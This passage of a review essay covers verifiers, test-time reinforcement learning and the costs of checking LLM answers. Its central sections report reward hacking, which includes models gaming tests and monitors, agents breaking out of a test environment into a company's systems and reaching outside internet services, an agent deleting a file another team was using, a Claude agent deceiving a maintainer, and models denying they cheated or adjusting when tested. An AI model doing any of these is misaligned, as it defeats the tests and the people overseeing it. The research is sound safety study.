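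These results show that a trained verifier can be useful in a large system and on problems with no final answer to check. They don't show how much of the success came from training and how much from the extensive search. The method also replaces reference solutions with expert grading, at least at the start. Wu and Raghunathan tried a meta-verifier in their own setting and found little effect, but they used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's specially trained model.

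### Training without any answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) can train a model on questions whose correct answers aren't known. It treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct and rewards answers that match it. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoVerRL* that these rewards became less reliable over time. In one small model, the share that were correct fell from about 95% to 80%. Training made the model's answers more uniform, including the wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer can't detect an error that most of the answers share.

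CoVerRL adds a verifier, which is the same model that generates the solutions. The model votes among 32 solutions by taking the most common answer, then checks up to eight of the solutions that gave it. The question stays in the training data only if the model approves most of the solutions it checks. The verifier's training labels also come from the vote, with the most common answer counted as correct and the rarest as wrong. The model also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

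| Model | TTRL, first answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

These are averages over three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Models trained with TTRL gained nothing by revising their answers, so CoVerRL did teach some ability to correct errors. With a frozen verifier, the benefit of revision almost disappeared.

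The verifier remained weak on difficult problems. Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own answers were 86.5% accurate on MATH-500, up from 54.0%, but only 58.8% accurate on AIME 2024. About 85% of its first answers on AIME were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the filter removed only about half of the wrong majority answers, even late in training.

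The verifier needed training data that balanced right and wrong examples. When the researchers combined voting with an earlier method that lacked this balance, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that later updates may also amplify a verifier's biases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the reliance on votes by using tools to check the evidence for an answer before training on it.

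### Coding agents trained on execution results

Programming offers a more dependable signal, because the results of running a program don't come from a language model. Coding agents already run code and read the results as they work, so training them on complete attempts also trains them to use this feedback. The reward typically comes from tests. As *SERA* (2026) explains, the standard benchmark SWE-bench counts a reported software problem as solved if the tests that failed before now pass and no other test breaks.

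Training requires many such tasks. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces their growth from SWE-Gym, the first training set built from real problems in software repositories, to SWE-smith, which created tens of thousands of tasks by adding bugs to working code. SWE-Universe later showed that developers could produce about a million.

According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), long attempts, infrequent rewards and incomplete tests all make this training difficult. An agent may take many actions before it gets a single verdict, and the verdict doesn't show which action caused a failure. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates its own tests and then filters the tasks. It uses adversarial attempts to look for leaks and reviews solutions to check that the tests judged them correctly. It then keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts, because GRPO gets no training signal from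 the others.

A pass-or-fail reward also discards the error messages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that trains on them directly. SDPO resembles self-trained verification, except that it trains the generator. The model writes a program, and the system runs it. The same model then reads the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in the original program. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the feedback made less probable and raises the probability of better alternatives.

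In one example, a user asks for all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. When the feedback "Don't include n" is added to its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens barely change. GRPO would have penalized every token in the failed answer equally.

On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The same problems apparently served for training and evaluation, and half of the final tests were also used in training, so neither figure predicts performance on new problems, though the comparison between the two methods is still fair. In a shorter run, training on program output alone reached only 39.9%, compared with 42.6% for training on the model's own successful solutions and 48.3% for training on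 both.

SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It helped larger Qwen models more than smaller ones and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments used short contest problems, so they are weaker evidence of how well the method would work for an agent that makes many changes across a large repository.

Other training procedures include several rounds of revision in each attempt. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) describes Kevin, a model trained this way, which writes GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and produces correct ones 82% of the time. Its weights do not change after training.

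### Updating the weights on a single problem

A model can also continue training while it works on a user's problem. *Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2025) updates the model after every failed attempt. Each update trains it to predict the words "Your answer is incorrect" after the question and the failed answer. The model then tries again with only the question in its context. The weights store what it learned from the failure, so the prompt doesn't fill up with failed answers.

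Li and colleagues tested this on problems that two small models had failed at first. With up to 32 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B solved an average of 68.2% across two mathematics and two programming sets, compared with 66.7% for resampling and 44.5% for Self-Refine. For Mistral-7B, the gain over resampling was only 0.5 points. On the mathematics problems, the verifier gave oracle feedback by comparing each answer with the answer key. Resampling had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it gives little evidence that the updates themselves helped.

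Richer feedback seems to make such updates more useful. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to individual programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as resampling or an ordinary feedback loop needed. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, error messages gave the model something to learn from before its first success.

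Scores for solution quality can also guide training before the model reaches its goal. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. Each run made 50 updates with 512 attempts per update, and the attempts often built on earlier solutions. Only the best solution mattered, so the training favoured exceptional attempts over a good average score.

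In one GPU programming contest, the resulting kernel ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by the unchanged model took 9,220, and the best human entry took 4,532. In a second GPU contest, the method did not beat the best human entry. It improved the known bound in a problem posed by Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, though independent attempts had already reached 0.380906. Updating a model this large takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that proposes changes of strategy, not the larger model that writes the solutions.

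Barnes got the opposite result with the same gpt-oss-120b model, also on GPU kernels. After one to five updates, 30.6% of the model's attempts were correct and faster than the reference program, down from 53.3%. Without any updates, the best of 64 attempts succeeded on each of the five tasks. Barnes found that the updates made the model concentrate on mediocre early successes, which made its attempts less varied.

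Yuksekgonul and colleagues succeeded with test-time training on GPU kernels, where speed gives a detailed score for every attempt. This counts against Barnes's suggestion that the method suits problems with sparse rewards. The runs by Yuksekgonul and colleagues also made at least ten times as many updates, rewarded the best attempts instead of the average, and reused promising solutions. These differences are a more likely explanation for the different results, although no experiment has tested them separately on the same kernels.

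## What happens when the verifier is wrong

A system that returns or rewards whatever its verifier accepts inherits the verifier's mistakes. A false rejection usually just leads to another attempt, unless the verifier rejects nearly every correct answer, as GPT-4 did when checking graph colourings. A false acceptance does more harm because the system stops searching and presents a wrong answer as verified.

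### How far to trust an accepted answer

The chance that an accepted answer is right is what Lu and colleagues called the verifier's precision. With p for the chance that an attempt is right, t for the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f for the false acceptance rate, their formula becomes

trust = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

They used it to compare verifiers, but it also shows how much the value of a verdict depends on the generator.

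A verifier that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten has t = 1 and f = 0.1. If the generator is right half the time, then out of 1,000 attempts the verifier accepts all 500 right answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so trust is 500/550, or about 91%. If the generator is right once in 100 attempts, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so trust is 10/109, or about 9%.

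Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the dependence plainer:

trust / (1 − trust) = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)

The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 10 here. For an accepted answer to be 99% likely to be right, the false acceptance rate must be about 1% when p is 0.5, but about 0.01% when p is 0.01. So the false acceptance rate has to be roughly a hundred times lower on the problems the generator is least likely to solve. Many verifiers are less accurate on those problems, as CoVerRL's trained verifier was on AIME.

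### Why more attempts don't raise trust

On each attempt, the chance that the verifier accepts the answer is a = pt + (1 − p)f. With K independent attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ, which approaches 1 as K grows. But whichever attempt the verifier accepts first, the chance that this answer is right is pt/a. That is the trust formula again, and K doesn't appear in it. With p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.1:

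| Attempts allowed | Some answer accepted | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 68.5% | 6.3% | 62.2% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 9.2% |

A system that stops after one attempt usually reports failure, which is at least accurate. After 50 attempts, it almost always returns an answer, which is almost always wrong.

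Across a collection of problems, trust falls as the budget grows. Suppose the generator solves 50 easy problems with probability 0.8 per attempt and 50 hard ones with probability 0.01, and the verifier is the same as before. After one attempt per problem, the system has accepted about 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so trust is 87%. After up to 50 attempts per problem, it has accepted about 53 right answers and 46 wrong ones, so trust is 53%. The system accepts answers to the easy problems early, so most later attempts go to hard problems, where an accepted answer is probably wrong.

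These calculations assume independent attempts, as in resampling. In a feedback loop, each revision depends on the verifier's last report. Good reports raise p, but they can also raise f by showing the model what the verifier checks.

### Resampling against weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests that come with each set as the verifier, and counted a program as right only if it also passed the many hidden tests added in extended versions of the sets. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

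Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues suspect this is because weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs. The trust formula predicts some of the difference without that explanation, because a lower p reduces trust even when f stays the same.

However many attempts a weak model makes, the answers it returns can't be right more often than its accepted answers are. If a strong model is right more often than that on a single attempt, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts. Some of the models in the experiment were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that a limited amount of work on those tests could raise the limit considerably.

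They then put a price on wrong answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs C, returning an accepted answer pays on average only when

trust > C / (1 + C)

If a wrong answer subtracts four times what a right answer adds (C = 4), an accepted answer must be more than 80% likely to be right to raise the expected total. In the example with 100 problems, one attempt at each then scores 40.5 − 4 × 5.95, or about 17. A second attempt lowers the total to about 6, and by 50 attempts it is far below zero. The measured results, also with C = 4, look similar. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though the calculation ignored the computing used. When the penalty for wrong answers was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The share of wrong answers rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models,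 and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Most of the wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests had common bugs. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A few failures are debatable, since a task may not specify whether an empty list should produce an error or an empty result.

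The experiment used older models and human-written tests that were assumed never to reject a correct program. A deployed system often has to generate its own tests, which can reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

The tests that grade larger programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, have the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all the developers' tests and found that some were certainly incorrect. Of these, 36.4% were wrong because they changed the program's behaviour beyond the fix, and others were wrong because the problem description was vague. Evaluations that ran only the test files changed in the original fix also notably overstated success. That error is easy to fix because the other tests already exist.

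*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways that tests can wrongly accept a patch. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, so the method traces which code a patch touches and generates tests that exercise it. Others run that code but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct, so the method writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then writes tests that reject them. The new tests must still accept correct patches that differ from the official one, or they would replace false acceptances with false rejections. The strengthened tests showed that published success rates were inflated.

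### What the same flaw does in training

If the verifier accepts a wrong answer at inference, the error affects only that answer. In training with GRPO, a wrong answer that passes the verifier gets the same reward as a right one, and the update makes similar answers more likely on later questions.

The harm depends on whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. If it accepted a random tenth of wrong answers, a wrong answer would earn 0.1 on average and a right one 1, so training would still favour right answers, only more slowly. Real mistakes are rarely random. A test suite with no decimals in it accepts every program whose only fault is mishandling decimals. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100 and produces a wrong answer of a kind that always passes in 5 out of 100. Both earn full reward, so training reinforces the wrong kind five times as often. For a given verifier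 and generator, f can be treated as fixed at inference, but it usually rises during training because the kind of wrong answer that passes makes up a growing share of the model's wrong answers.

When a verifier is wrong, a model can raise its measured reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that almost no nontrivial reward function is specified perfectly, and that stronger optimization finds gaps its designers never thought of. More search power, which is welcome in most of machine learning, therefore works against developers when the verifier is wrong.

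An obvious response is to add a monitor that penalizes cheating. Suppose that success earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, and a forbidden shortcut always succeeds but draws a penalty L if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. The shortcut pays better on average if

1 − dL > p

With L = 1 and p = 0.9, the monitor needs to catch only a little over 10% of shortcuts for honesty to have a higher expected reward than cheating. With p = 0.05, it has to catch over 95%. So the incentive to cheat is strongest on the problems the model can't solve. A larger penalty helps only if the monitor catches some shortcuts, and the model can learn ones that the monitor misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses incentives of this sort and concludes that further training can make an agent better at evading its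 monitor and therefore less safe. On this analysis, a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive.

### Habits that outlast the verifier

Repairing a flawed verifier doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to get the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, as the calculation above predicts. Gui regards this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

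That is plausible, but the experiment tested finished models, so it couldn't show how they acquired the behaviour. A stuck programmer will also look for an existing fix. Better evidence would come from two models that differ only in their training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points to the nearest published comparison. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs on one benchmark, while its relative R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checks, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, and rightly, because V3 had also received ordinary assistant training and R1-Zero had not.

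Reward hacking can persist without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a long series of text games that contained a deliberate loophole. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they found it. After using it once, they were much more likely to use it again than their overall rate would suggest. The paper calls hacking addictive, though a simpler explanation is that the agent's discovery of the loophole stays in its context for the rest of the run. The other two models in the study never used the loophole in this setting.

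A model can exploit a verifier at inference by chance, when blind resampling produces a bad answer that passes, or deliberately, when an agent uses tools to look for one. That search can take the agent far outside its task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

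### Measured rates

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against using a single figure to cover exploiting visible tests, interfering with the test environment and neglecting whatever isn't measured. The table shows the range of rates in each of three 2026 tests.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks, May | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
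| Cybersecurity tasks, July | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Ordinary agent tasks, December | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The May figures come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The two Claude models with no exploits solved 86% and 88% of the tasks, more than GPT-4o's 80%, so a model can do well on the benchmark without cheating.

The July figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task or broke its rules, and GPT-5.4 did this in 67 of 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating. One task was impossible because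 of a configuration error, so p was zero and no honest attempt could have earned anything. The model that received it kept trying until it contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

The security company Gray Swan ran the December test. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

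A low average rate of reward hacking may hide higher rates on harder problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. It also found that hacking tended to decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only shifted to harder tasks as the models learned to solve the easier ones.

### Whether better grading can contain it

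Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, discussed this problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that developers reward models for high scores, not for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He connected this to what he sees as a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. His example was a Claude agent that deceived a software maintainer who was blocking its assigned goal. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in another of the lectures that systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, a low rate of misbehavior on a test may be partly due to the model recognizing the test.

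Others expect better grading to keep the problem manageable, through more thorough tests, checks that the model never trains against, and several verifiers with different weaknesses. The spread in the Gray Swan results is fairly good evidence for this view. If reinforcement learning made reward hacking unavoidable, models of similar ability shouldn't differ by a factor of ten or more, and Google's rate shouldn't have fallen from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Something the developers do makes a large difference, though we can't tell from the rates what it is.

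OpenAI says it made alignment improvements to several parts of GPT-6 Astra's training, from the initial data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only weak support for the optimistic view, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and because fewer flags are good evidence of better behaviour only if its monitoring is about as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's.

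Using several verifiers can help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. In the earlier example, the generator is right once in 100 attempts and the verifier accepts a tenth of wrong answers. If a second verifier were equally good and its mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1% of wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 9% to 50%. But if the second verifier accepts half of the wrong answers that the first one lets through, both accept 5% of wrong answers, and the share rises only to 17%. Model verifiers often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different model families, so adding a second model helps less than adding a different kind of check, such as running the program.

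One could also train the verifier to resist exploitation. The talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* describes a proposal to train a grader in a two-player contest, where it learns to tell hacking from honest work while an opponent tries to fool it. The proposal has no results yet.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) leaves the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Its method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of weights to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, the resulting update changes only these added weights, which the developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could remove even hacks the monitor had missed. The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than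 penalizing hacks did, and sometimes failed to remove the hacking.

Christiano's disagreement with the optimists is narrower than his headline warning suggests. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the first claim. It can't settle the second, because all of it comes from models whose cheating people could still identify.

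### Why a verifier loses value once a model has trained on it

After training, a developer may want to use the same verifier to screen the model's answers. The verifier will usually be a poorer check than its original error rate suggests, because training has removed the mistakes it could catch and left those it couldn't.

Suppose that before training, 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of these and 6 of the 60 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has an 87% chance of being right, compared with 40% for all answers. Training against this verifier leaves 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. It removes most of the errors that the verifier used to reject, so perhaps 12 of the remaining 15 pass. An accepted answer now has an 88% chance of being right, barely above the 85% for all answers. A fresh verifier that still caught nine tenths of the 15 errors would raise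 that chance to 98%. These numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues describe the same mechanism when they warn that monitors that work early in training may later stop detecting reward hacking.

A verifier can accept wrong answers when it is used to score them, just as it can when it is used to screen them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the ordinary HumanEval tests both to select programs and to grade them.

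A verifier loses more of its value when the reward relies on it more directly. When Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator in a loop with their verifier, the verifier supplied only feedback and the reward came from an answer key, so a solution that fooled the verifier gained nothing if its final answer was wrong. A proof checker can supply both feedback and reward, since it accepts no invalid proof however long a model trains against it. But the model can still exploit any gap between the formal statement and what people meant, and training will push it to do so.

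For other verifiers, the remedy is to keep one out of training and use it only for auditing. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this in an experiment with four coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A deliberately leaky evaluator supplies the reward on 1,461 contest problems, while a strict one only audits the results. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much of the apparent progress is false, and the model gets no reward for reducing it. But developers can still spoil the audit if they retrain whenever a model fails the strict evaluation and release the first version that passes. They are then selecting models for passing the audit, much as resampling selects answers.

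## What each approach costs

Even an error-free verifier costs money to build and run, and the extra attempts it requires cost money too. In training, the developer pays most of this before release, whereas the cost of an external feedback loop recurs on every query.

Let F be the fixed cost of training, L the average cost of answering a query with the loop, and T the cost of answering it with the trained model alone. After N queries, the loop has cost NL and training has cost F + NT. The two are equal when

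N = F / (L − T)

Suppose that training costs $200,000 and that a query costs $0.05 with the feedback loop and $0.01 with the trained model. Training then saves $0.04 per query and pays for itself after 5 million queries. At 10,000 queries a day, that takes about 16 months.

The formula assumes that both systems give equally good answers, which is a lot to ask of a model with no checker. But a developer can train the model and keep the verifier. Suppose that an attempt costs $0.01 and succeeds one time in five, so that resampling until the verifier accepts takes five attempts on average and costs $0.05. If training raises the success rate to four in five, the average falls to 1.25 attempts, or $0.0125. The break-even point is then 5.3 million queries, barely more than before, and the system still checks every answer. (This ignores the cost of running the verifier and treats all questions as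 equally hard.)

### What the formula leaves out

Training often makes a model write more, which raises T. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 36-billion-parameter model on programming contests. Its average answer grew from about 20,000 tokens to 60,000, and accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the number of tokens by the same factor. If longer reasoning raises T from $0.01 to $0.03 in the hypothetical case, the break-even point doubles to 10 million queries. If T reaches $0.05, training never pays for itself.

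Long answers also raise F. With answers averaging 100,000 tokens, one training step took Zhang and colleagues about four hours on 256 A100 chips. Assuming a rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, each step would cost about $1,500, and $200,000 would buy about 130 steps.

Developers also replace their models. A model that stays in service for six months has to answer all 5 million queries in that time to recover the $200,000, or about 830,000 a month. The savings shrink as computing gets cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If L and T both fell at that rate, all future savings would total about 39% of one year's savings at today's prices. The hypothetical developer would then need about 12.8 million queries a year to ever recover the $200,000. This calculation is harsh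 because it assumes the loop can move to each cheaper model at no cost, but it shows why a long payback period is risky.

Building a verifier can add to the cost of either approach. If training can use an existing answer key and only the feedback loop needs a new $50,000 verifier, the break-even point falls to 3.75 million queries. If only training needs the verifier, because users' code already comes with tests, it rises to 6.25 million.

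Revision also adds delay, because each revision has to wait for the report on the last one, while fresh attempts can run at the same time. For agents, the waits are long. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4%, but Kimi averaged about 30 minutes per task and Opus about 87. A better model can reduce both delay and errors. In OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, compared with 75 minutes and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

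### Why long loops get expensive

In a loop that keeps its history, the model reads everything again in every round. If each round adds m tokens, the model reads m tokens in the first round, 2m in the second, and so on. Over n rounds, the total is

m(1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1)/2

The total input across all rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds nearly quadruples it. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses this total to estimate the cost of its agents' input with and without caching.

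With caching, the provider stores its processing of text that the model has already read and charges less when the same text comes back. If reading a cached token costs a fraction c of the price of a new one, the input costs as much as

mn + c × m × n(n − 1)/2

new tokens. Caching shrinks the squared term but doesn't remove it. With m = 2,000 and c = 0.1:

| Rounds | Input tokens read | Equivalent in new tokens, with caching | Resampling, no caching |
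|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 420,000 | 78,000 | 40,000 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | 345,000 | 100,000 |

After 21 rounds, the cached text has cost as much as all the new text. Resampling sends only the original question each time, so its total input grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

Agents spend most of their tokens on rereading. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) covers coding-agent records in which cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and the model's own output only 0.36%. Caching makes this rereading much cheaper. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer who used Claude Opus for 28 days. The list price was $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. Because 99.3% of the input came from the cache, the bill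 was 88.6% lower than it would have been without caching.

An obvious way to save more is to delete old material from the history, but this can raise the bill. A cache works only up to the first change in the text, so deleting something early means paying full price once for everything after it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when deletion pays. Let B be the number of tokens deleted, S the number that follow them, and R the number of requests still to come. Deletion saves money if

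R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones (c = 0.1), which is at the expensive end of the current prices the paper cites, deleting 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 after them pays off only if more than 45 requests remain. In the paper's experiments, hiding all but the latest ten tool outputs cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models when cached and new tokens cost the same, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens cost a tenth as much. The agents also tended to take more steps when information was missing. So once a loop has built up a long history, it is usually better to keep adding to it or to restart from the original question than to keep trimming it.

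### Revising or starting again with the same budget

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made the classic comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama write short programs, explain any test failures and attempt repairs. They then compared the success rate with that of the same number of fresh attempts checked by the same tests, counting both first drafts and repairs towards the total.

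Whether repair beat fresh attempts depended on how Olausson and colleagues divided the budget between first drafts and repairs. On 300 programming problems from the APPS dataset, GPT-4 with ten first drafts and one repair of each succeeded 1.05 times as often as with 20 fresh attempts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it succeeded only 0.97 times as often as with 22 fresh attempts. They suggest that having more first drafts makes it more likely that one is close enough to a correct program to repair. When human programmers explained the errors in place of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

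These models are old, but Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 on 456 hard contest problems. Their model solved about 34% with one answer of 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, it solved about 49% by criticizing and revising a single solution, and about 45% by writing several solutions and picking one. Revision levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such chains of revision in parallel raised this to 61%, at an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

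In this experiment, the same model did all the checking. The 61% equals the share of problems on which an earlier version of the model got at least one of 16 fresh attempts right. Those 16 attempts would use about a million tokens, and a system with a sound verifier could return the right one. Without such a verifier, the experiment used about seven times as many tokens.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite in mathematics and programming, where independent attempts beat attempts that built on earlier ones. Proposed explanations include longer contexts and less exploration. The results probably differ because of what the model receives. In that study, later attempts followed earlier solutions, whereas Zhang's model received a critique of one solution and had been trained to revise. Zhang's model also saw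 only the latest attempt, so its context didn't keep growing. This fits Wu and Raghunathan's finding that revision beat resampling for a model trained in a loop but not for one trained only with RLVR.

Making several fresh attempts requires a good way to choose among them. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compared two ways for models to write database queries with the same budget. Using the database to correct queries raised GPT-4o's score for similarity to the reference answers from 0.527 to 0.542. Drawing three queries and taking the first to return any result lowered it to 0.467. A query can return a result and still be wrong, so this selection rule lost most of the benefit of having three candidates.

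*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares the costs of a wider range of methods. This selection covers 150 mathematics problems. The total multiplies tokens by calls, as the benchmark's own efficiency score does:

| Method | Average tokens | Model calls | Total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 791 | 1 | 791 | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1,804 | 1 | 1,804 | 69.5% |
| CoVe, self-checking without tools | 2,019 | 1 | 2,019 | 75.0% |
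| RARR, with search | 533 | 2 | 1,066 | 76.3% |
| Reflexion, with tools | 1,712 | 4 | 6,848 | 74.5% |
| RATT, with search | 2,185 | 3 | 6,555 | 78.7% |

RATT scored 2.4 points higher than RARR but used about six times as many tokens. With 150 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the ranking of the correction methods is uncertain. The differences in token use are much clearer. Reasoning models, which already do some checking before they answer, gained only marginally from further correction on the benchmark and took longer to respond. The benchmark doesn't compare correction with majority voting at the same token use, so it can't establish that correction was the best use of the extra tokens.

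### Dividing compute between solving and checking

When the verifier is itself a language model, every check uses compute that could have gone into another solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the total as

C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of times the verifier checks each one, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 checks per solution, 16 solutions cost as much as 1,040 solutions without checks.

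Earlier studies had compared methods by the number of solutions alone. On that measure, a trained verifier looked efficient, because it matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues included the cost of checking, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. The pattern held for other models, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B:

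| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Improvement over voting | Compute needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
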